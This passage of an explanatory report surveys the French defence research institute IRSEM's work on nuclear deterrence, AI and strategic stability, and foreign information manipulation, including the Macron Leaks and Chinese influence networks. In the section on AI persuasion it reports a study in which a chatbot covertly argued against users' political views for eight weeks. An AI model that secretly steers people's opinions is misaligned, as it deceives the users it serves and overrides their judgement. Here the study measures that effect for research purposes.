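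A program that extracts arguments automatically has to find the claims in a text and the reasons given for them, then work out which statements support or contradict one another. This is harder than counting keywords because people can use the same words to argue opposite cases, and much online argument is ironic or leaves its premises unstated. If this worked well, researchers could follow how an argument and its replies spread across far more posts than they could read.

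When the project closed, IRSEM reported "significant" scientific results and said publications would follow, but it gave no error rates or examples. A useful test would compare the program's output with the judgements of several trained readers, on controversies that were not in its training data. Even an accurate program would show only what people argued online, not whether those arguments changed anyone's mind.

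A new position suggests that the institute wants to do more with data. In May 2026 Amélie Férey joined IRSEM as director of data projects and institutional relations. She had run the defence research laboratory at Ifri since 2021, and her doctoral thesis, later a book, examined how Israel and the United States justify targeted killings. She knows the ethical debate about remote warfare well. IRSEM has not announced which data projects she will direct, and data is only part of her role.

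### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are a much more established part of IRSEM's programme. Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh anything it could hope to gain. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, so France always keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis.

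A submarine deterrent depends on its boats staying hidden. Suppose a country has two missile submarines at sea and a rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the rival will find both 1 per cent of the time. If the chance of finding each rises to 70 per cent, the rival will find both 49 per cent of the time. Few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds, but the country with the submarines would have good reason to worry. The real risk could be higher, because a sensor good enough to find one boat may well find the other.

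Much of IRSEM's recent nuclear work responds to Russia's war against Ukraine. *The Return of Tactical Nuclear Weapons?* (de Champchesnel, 2023), a 58-page report from April 2023, discusses weapons designed for use on or near a battlefield. These usually have a shorter range than strategic weapons, and often a smaller yield, but no agreed line divides the two. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, did not cover them. De Champchesnel also published a brief that month on whether Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. In August 2023, Céline Marangé, IRSEM's specialist on Russia and Ukraine, published a brief on whether Russian nuclear threats were mere intimidation.

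Tactical nuclear weapons matter for stability because a leader who is losing a conventional war might think a small nuclear strike would stop the enemy without bringing full retaliation. Some strategists conclude that the other side needs small weapons too, so it can answer in kind. Others reply that such weapons make nuclear war easier to start, and that nobody under attack could be sure the next strike would also be small. France takes the second view in its doctrine, which refuses to treat any nuclear weapon as a battlefield weapon.

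IRSEM has also studied states without nuclear weapons. In a 2022 report listed by IRSEM, Timothée Albessard examined whether Japan can use its nuclear latency as a diplomatic lever. Latency is the technical ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having one. De Champchesnel wrote a 2021 report on the nuclear weapons ban treaty, which France opposes. Jeangène Vilmer wrote about the same subject in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2020, outside IRSEM's own series, and called the norm against nuclear weapons "forever-emerging".

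The most varied collection is number 39 of *Les Champs de Mars*, Adrien Schu's *Enjeux nucléaires* (2025). Two of its eight articles are historical, one about the beginnings of the French bomb and the other about a late-1970s debate over whether France should deploy neutron bombs. Three concern Ukraine: Dimitri Minic reconstructs Russian doctrinal debates since the Cold War, Maïlys Mangin studies how Western countries interpreted Russia's threats, and Schu considers what the war means for theories of deterrence. The other three cover American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, American protection of allies in north-east Asia, and the failure to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material. According to IRSEM's summary, none is mainly about AI.

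### How AI could affect strategic stability

AI could disturb deterrence even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon. It might first change how quickly governments detect and respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Software that combined satellite and radar data faster could give leaders more time to think. It could also lead military staffs to expect faster decisions, especially if they believed the enemy had automated its own.

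In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A better program might not have raised the alarm, but an officer who had seen that program be right a thousand times might also have been less willing to doubt it. Renault describes the opposite error, in which people dismissed a correct warning because it did not fit what they believed. Making a system more sensitive reduces missed attacks but usually produces more false alarms, so neither case shows how sensitive a nuclear warning system should be.

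AI could also help to find hidden forces by searching satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for signs of mobile launchers or submarines. Even if AI could not find them all, a government that feared losing its forces might disperse them, put them on higher alert or let commanders fire without further orders. A rival could see any of these steps as preparation for an attack.

IRSEM has studied this problem in conventional war. In a brief announced in IRSEM's May 2026 newsletter, Captain Béatrice Hainaut examined the use of commercial satellite images for targeting during that year's war in Iran. Planet, an American company, stopped distributing its images of Iran and nearby conflict zones at the US government's request. Hainaut found that such restrictions were hard to enforce because so many companies, as well as governments, now supply images. Her conclusion applies more to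 fixed bases than to nuclear submarines, which satellites cannot photograph under water.

Finally, AI might introduce errors into the systems that carry information and orders between leaders and their forces. A planning program could leave out an option, a summary could omit an analyst's doubt, or an intruder could feed the software false data. The leader would still make the decision, but with incomplete or false information. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States committed to keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rules out an automatic launch, but much of the risk from these errors remains.

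None of the IRSEM titles in these lists deals with AI in nuclear warning or command. The best-known French work on the subject is by Héloïse Fayet of Ifri, who wrote a 2023 paper for the European Leadership Network on French thinking about AI and nuclear command. She also wrote the article on north-east Asia in *Les Champs de Mars*, so IRSEM has published her work on deterrence, but not on AI.

Secrecy limits all of these studies. A researcher can use speeches, military journals and budgets to establish what a government says its weapons are for, when that changed and where officials contradict one another, as Minic's work on Russian doctrine does. Public sources can also reveal new bases and missile tests, but not how often a warning system gives false alarms, how well a navy can track submarines, or which programs prepare the information that reaches a president. The dangers of AI depend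 mostly on these undisclosed facts, and a ministry researcher with access to them would not be free to publish them.

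## Investigations of information manipulation

Influence campaigns are easier for IRSEM to study than nuclear warning systems because they have to reach the public to work, and so leave traces that researchers can examine without access to secrets. Since 2017 the institute's researchers have defined the problem, reconstructed particular campaigns and traced some of the organisations behind them. They have found it much harder to establish what the campaigns achieved.

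### The 2018 report

In September 2017 IRSEM and CAPS, the foreign ministry's policy planning staff, formed a joint working group on foreign interference. They did so on their own initiative, a few months after hackers tried to disrupt the French presidential election. A year later Jeangène Vilmer, Escorcia and colleagues (2018) presented their findings in *Information Manipulation*, a report of about 200 pages with fifty recommendations. They had visited twenty countries, interviewed about a hundred officials, academics, journalists and NGO staff, and reviewed the academic literature.

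The report covers only campaigns by foreign states and concentrates on Russia, the main threat according to its interviewees and the literature. The choice of interviewees probably contributed to that result. Sixteen of the twenty countries covered by the interviews were in Europe, counting Russia and Ukraine, and none was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, although the report includes short case studies from all three.

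The report rejected the term "fake news" because much harmful material is not strictly false, and because politicians use the term for any report they dislike. It considered "disinformation" the least bad of the common alternatives. But that term includes falsehoods spread without hostile intent, such as Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which by the report's account caused panic in the United States, and it leaves out exaggerated or slanted versions of true stories.

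The 2018 report *Information Manipulation: A Challenge for Our Democracies* uses the term "information manipulation" for a coordinated campaign that spreads false or knowingly distorted information with the political intention to cause harm. A network of accounts that spreads a forged bank record to damage a candidate meets all three criteria. A newspaper that prints a mistake does not, nor does an embassy that openly defends its government's policy.

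The definition helps separate manipulation from ordinary diplomacy, but two of its criteria, coordination and intention, are hard to apply. Coordination is judged by signs such as the same material appearing through bloggers, embassies and state media, and does not require that anybody gave orders. These signs can also appear when people simply agree. The study includes intention in its definition even though it objects that the intention behind disinformation is rarely clear. Investigators can often show that accounts acted together, but they usually have to infer why.

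Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues considered both psychological and social causes. People prefer information that confirms what they already believe, and surprising stories spread quickly. Distrust of institutions, a weakened press and disappointment with the internet add to the problem. They drew on the historian Marc Bloch, who studied rumours in the trenches of the First World War. He concluded in 1921 that false news spreads only where people are already disposed to believe it. If he was right, deleting a false story does little to change the conditions that let it spread.

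Their main advice to governments was therefore to intervene as little as possible and let journalists, NGOs and other parts of civil society lead. They also recommended:

- a permanent government body to detect and counter manipulation
- media education for adults as well as children
- parliamentary inquiries and more money for research
- rules requiring platforms to disclose who pays for advertising
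- new laws where necessary, without overregulation that would itself divide the public.

Some of the other proposals are hard to reconcile with this restraint. The paper suggested that states could "neutralize" manipulative accounts through suspension or cyberattacks and support like-minded ones, for instance by training them. It also warned against counter-propaganda and acknowledged that exposure of a clandestine operation would strengthen conspiracy theorists. It did not explain how a government could attack hostile accounts and train friendly ones without running that risk.

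### The Macron Leaks

The attack on the 2017 election was the report's main French case. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) later gave a full account of it in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, published by IRSEM and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He brought together press investigations, analyses by security companies and statements by Emmanuel Macron's campaign staff, and did not claim to reveal anything new.

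The hackers began sending deceptive emails to Macron's campaign staff in December 2016. Some linked to imitation login pages at addresses such as "onedrive-en-marche.fr", which included the name of Macron's movement, En Marche. Another seemed to come from the campaign's digital manager, Mounir Mahjoubi, and offered advice on preventing cyberattacks, but the sender's address was missing one letter. The hackers got into the accounts of at least five of Macron's close colleagues. The latest stolen email dates from 24 April 2017, the day after the first round of voting.

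On 3 May, two hours before Macron's televised debate with Marine Le Pen, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted forged documents about a secret offshore account. Le Pen alluded to such an account during the debate. The stolen files followed two days later, just before the legal ban on campaigning that precedes a French vote.

| Paris time, 5 May 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.37 p.m. | William Craddick, founder of the American site Disobedient Media, announces a "major leak" on Twitter |
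| 7.59 p.m. | Links to the files appear on PasteBin, a text-sharing site |
| 8.35 p.m. | The links appear on 4chan |
| 8.49 p.m. | Jack Posobiec, a pro-Trump activist, tweets them with the hashtag #MacronLeaks |
| 9.31 p.m. | WikiLeaks tweets the links to a much larger international audience |
| 11.30 p.m. | The broadcasting regulator asks television and radio not to repeat election information from online platforms |
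| 11.56 p.m. | The campaign announces that hackers have stolen its files and mixed them with forgeries |
| Midnight | The ban on campaigning begins |

The 15-gigabyte release included 21,075 emails. The hashtag appeared in 47,000 tweets within three and a half hours and in almost half a million within a day. One data scientist identified nearly 18,000 automated accounts in the wider campaign. Posobiec told the BBC's *Macron Leaks* that the user who posted the forged bank documents had told him to expect a bigger story. According to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks*, releasing everything at once exploited journalists' inability to check so much material quickly.

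French institutions were ready. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, had held a workshop for political parties in October 2016, and every party in parliament attended except Le Pen's National Front. The day after the leak, the electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents of the files, and most traditional outlets agreed to wait until after the vote. Macron's campaign had kept sensitive discussions out of email and had filled decoy accounts with fake documents to waste the hackers' time.

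A member of Macron's team later said that the obviously fake decoys had also helped the campaign pass off genuine emails as forgeries, including one about laying off staff after the election. A journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that about 80 per cent were genuine.

#### Who was responsible

When Jeangène Vilmer wrote, the evidence against Russia was circumstantial. The security company Trend Micro had connected the deceptive emails to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Some leaked spreadsheets contained the name of a man whom a Russian newspaper traced to a GRU unit, but a forger could have planted it. ANSSI's director said the attack was so simple that almost anyone could have carried it out, and France accused nobody. Three weeks after the election, Boris Toucas had written in CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* that the source might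 never be known.

Governments have since been much more definite about who was responsible. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of cyberattacks, including the one on Macron's campaign. In April 2025, the French foreign ministry publicly blamed the GRU for the attempt to destabilise the election. The attribution of the hack is therefore firm, although no court has tried the officers.

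Jeangène Vilmer treated the rumours, the hack and the leak as separate acts that might have had different perpetrators. American far-right activists did much of the early promotion, and investigators linked the forged bank documents to the web infrastructure of an American neo-Nazi site. He could not establish how the stolen files had reached the activists, or whether they knew where the files came from.

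#### Why it failed

Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote. Jeangène Vilmer attributes the leak's failure to France's preparation and quick response, and draws fifteen lessons from them, but he thinks luck also played a large part. Macron became a favourite only in early February, so the attackers had little time to find damaging material. The emails contained none, and the forgeries were clumsy. Most of the accounts that promoted the leak wrote in English, and the late release left little time for the story to spread.

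The simplest lessons are the most likely to work elsewhere. Any campaign can assume that someone will eventually publish its emails, and can report hacking attempts as they happen. A neutral agency can warn every party without seeming to favour one. Researchers can also prepare, as several did by watching the networks that later spread the leak, which let them tell reporters within hours that American activists were promoting it. The ban on campaigning is harder to copy, and a country with a weaker press could not count on editors to hold back.

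These lessons come from a single case, and Macron's victory does not prove that they worked. He had led Le Pen by 20 to 25 points in the polls, and Jeangène Vilmer himself thought Macron would probably have won even with a weaker defence.

### China and the 2021 report

A French commentator complained in Theatrum Belli's *Manipulations de l’information et guerres d’influence* that the 2018 report treated Russia as the enemy and gave China only four pages. In 2021, Jeangène Vilmer and Paul Charon, IRSEM's specialist on Chinese influence, published *Les opérations d'influence chinoises*, which is more than 600 pages long.

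IRSEM's *Chinese Influence Operations: A Machiavellian Moment* argues that China long tried mainly to attract foreigners but had come to rely more on infiltration and coercion, and that its methods were coming to resemble Russia's. The title refers to Machiavelli's advice that it is safer for a ruler to be feared than loved. Much of the analysis is organised around two Chinese concepts. The "United Front" is the Communist Party's policy of winning over or neutralising people outside the party, including Chinese communities abroad. The "Three Warfares" are the army's use of public opinion, psychological pressure and legal argument to weaken an opponent without fighting.

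Charon and Jeangène Vilmer worked mainly from open sources. They identified the party, state, army and commercial bodies involved, described the methods those bodies used, and tested the argument on particular cases. The country studies cover Taiwan, Singapore, Sweden and Canada. Two other studies follow online campaigns, one against the Hong Kong protesters in 2019 and one in 2020 that blamed the United States for Covid-19. Charon and Jeangène Vilmer compared the Covid campaign to a Soviet operation of the 1980s that blamed the CIA for AIDS.

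The method is good at showing how an apparently independent newspaper, association or company is connected to the Chinese state, but less good at showing who ordered a particular action. The China report also covers everything from public diplomacy to clandestine operations, so a reader can easily come to regard a lawful cultural event or university partnership as part of a hostile campaign. The 2018 report had tried to avoid this problem by setting aside the word "influence", on the grounds that every state that can influence others tries to, and that this is not wrong in itself.

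Charon and Jeangène Vilmer concluded that China had won some tactical successes but failed strategically, because its aggressiveness had damaged its image. China's image had worsened in many Western countries, but the pandemic and the repression in Hong Kong and Xinjiang could also explain that.

China's embassy in Paris denounced the report. Russia had reacted similarly in 2018, when its foreign ministry's spokeswoman suggested that IRSEM and CAPS might have been "fulfilling an order". IRSEM's usual disclaimer applied in both cases, so the French defence ministry could allow publication without adopting the conclusions as French policy. A foreign government had some reason to doubt that distinction in 2021, because Jeangène Vilmer, a co-author, was the institute's director, whom the minister had appointed. He remained director until 2022, and the other author, Charon, was still publishing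 on Chinese influence for IRSEM in October 2025.

### Baybridge

Charon wrote *Baybridge* (2025) with Tadaweb, a company that makes software for open-source investigations. The 80-page study examines a much smaller part of the Chinese system and is named after the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangzhou. According to IRSEM's *La Lettre* (2025), digital marketing firms in this area used hundreds of false news sites to reach readers in dozens of countries. Charon and Tadaweb mapped the infrastructure, traced its connections to the Chinese state's propaganda bodies and analysed what the sites published.

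Investigators usually connect such sites through details that the operators fail to vary, including servers, registration records, page templates and identical articles posted at the same time. In February 2024, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had used such evidence to link 123 sites posing as local news outlets in thirty countries to a public relations firm in Shenzhen, also in the Greater Bay Area. One shared detail is not enough, because unrelated sites can use the same server or buy the same template, but coincidence becomes unlikely when several details point to the same company.

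The Baybridge sites mixed cheerful stories about China and international harmony with aggressive pro-Kremlin material. The translations were poor, the articles seemed unedited, and the messages contradicted one another. IRSEM calls the operation "remarkably ineffective" and says the firms may have been more interested in collecting public money than in persuading anyone. A contractor paid by the number of sites or articles would have little reason to care whether people read them.

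This usefully corrects studies that treat a network's size as a measure of its power. But bad translation and contradictory stories are flaws in the firms' output and don't show what readers thought of it. Language models can now fix the translation cheaply, and an automated editor could remove many of the contradictions, but neither would give the sites an audience.

### Do such campaigns change minds, and does AI help?

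Bozalka wrote IRSEM's brief on AI and information warfare in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when public discussion often concerned how cheaply AI systems could produce false text and images. In 2019, Jeangène Vilmer had already predicted that better editing of voices and video would make false material almost impossible to detect. Later experiments measured persuasion directly, rather than the production or detection of false material.

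In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they show that AI changed what people did, not only the opinions they reported.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a method closer to information manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

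Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to mention it. But influence campaigns usually face the same problem, since they have to reach people who are thinking about something else. Using a more persuasive model to write a Baybridge article would make no difference if nobody read it. Systems that people already choose to talk to at length may be the greater danger.

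Investigations like IRSEM's can count a network's sites, posts and perhaps its readers, but they cannot show that it changed minds. That requires knowing what the same people would have thought without it, which experiments estimate by comparing randomly chosen groups. Outside an experiment, the people who see a campaign often differ from everyone else before it begins. For example, many of those who shared the Macron files already supported the far right.

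Even the number of posts can mislead, because the half a million tweets with the #MacronLeaks hashtag included many that mocked the leak or blamed Russia for it. By the Saturday, the conversation had become more French and more critical. Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that measuring the effectiveness of manipulation was "almost impossible". From their interviews, they concluded that manipulation rarely creates new opinions but can spread doubt and sometimes push people to act on views they already hold. They added that a message reaching only 2 per cent of a population could be dangerous if those people were violent. This is a good reason to investigate small campaigns, but it does not justify their more confident claims about the "very real" effects of manipulation in general.

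### The 2018 law and VIGINUM

IRSEM's clearest influence on French information policy was on the adoption of the term "information manipulation". Macron announced a law against "fake news" on 4 January 2018, eight months before the report appeared, so the report did not prompt the law. But its writers had been recommending the term in internal notes since the start of that year. Jean-Yves Le Drian, the foreign minister, supported it in a speech on 4 April that also mentioned the coming report. In May an amendment changed the bill's title from a law against "false information" to one on fighting "information manipulation".

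This sequence comes from Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues, who had an interest in claiming the credit, but Le Drian's speech supports their account. They also had good access to French diplomats. According to *Diplomacy dies in darkness*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, they first released the report informally at the annual conference of French ambassadors. CAPS, which belongs to the foreign ministry, shared the work, so IRSEM cannot take sole credit for the change of name.

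Parliament passed the law on 20 November 2018, after the Senate rejected it twice. In the three months before a vote, candidates and parties can ask a judge to stop the spread of false or misleading claims, and the broadcasting regulator can suspend a channel under a foreign state's influence. The law does not require an intention to harm, which is one of the report's three criteria. Its emergency powers apply only around elections, although the report had warned against treating manipulation as an electoral problem. Jeangène Vilmer doubted that the law would achieve much, because a judge can act only if a claim is manifestly false, deliberately spread on a massive scale, and likely to disturb the peace or compromise the vote.

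The connection with VIGINUM is weaker. France created the agency in July 2021, under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, to detect foreign digital interference. Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues had recommended a permanent body of this kind three years earlier, and their working group had set out to explore an inter-agency task force. But they noted that most of the countries concerned already had one, so French officials could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Hostile online campaigns against France after the murder of the teacher Samuel Paty in October 2020 were a more immediate cause. The government had formed a temporary task force to follow them.

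VIGINUM's founding decree covers operations in which a foreign actor deliberately spreads manifestly false or misleading claims on a massive scale, by artificial or automated means, in a way that could harm the nation's fundamental interests. Like the report, it focuses on foreign interference and is not limited to elections. But its wording on massive, artificial and automated distribution closely follows the 2018 law, and it requires likely harm, whereas the report required intent to harm.
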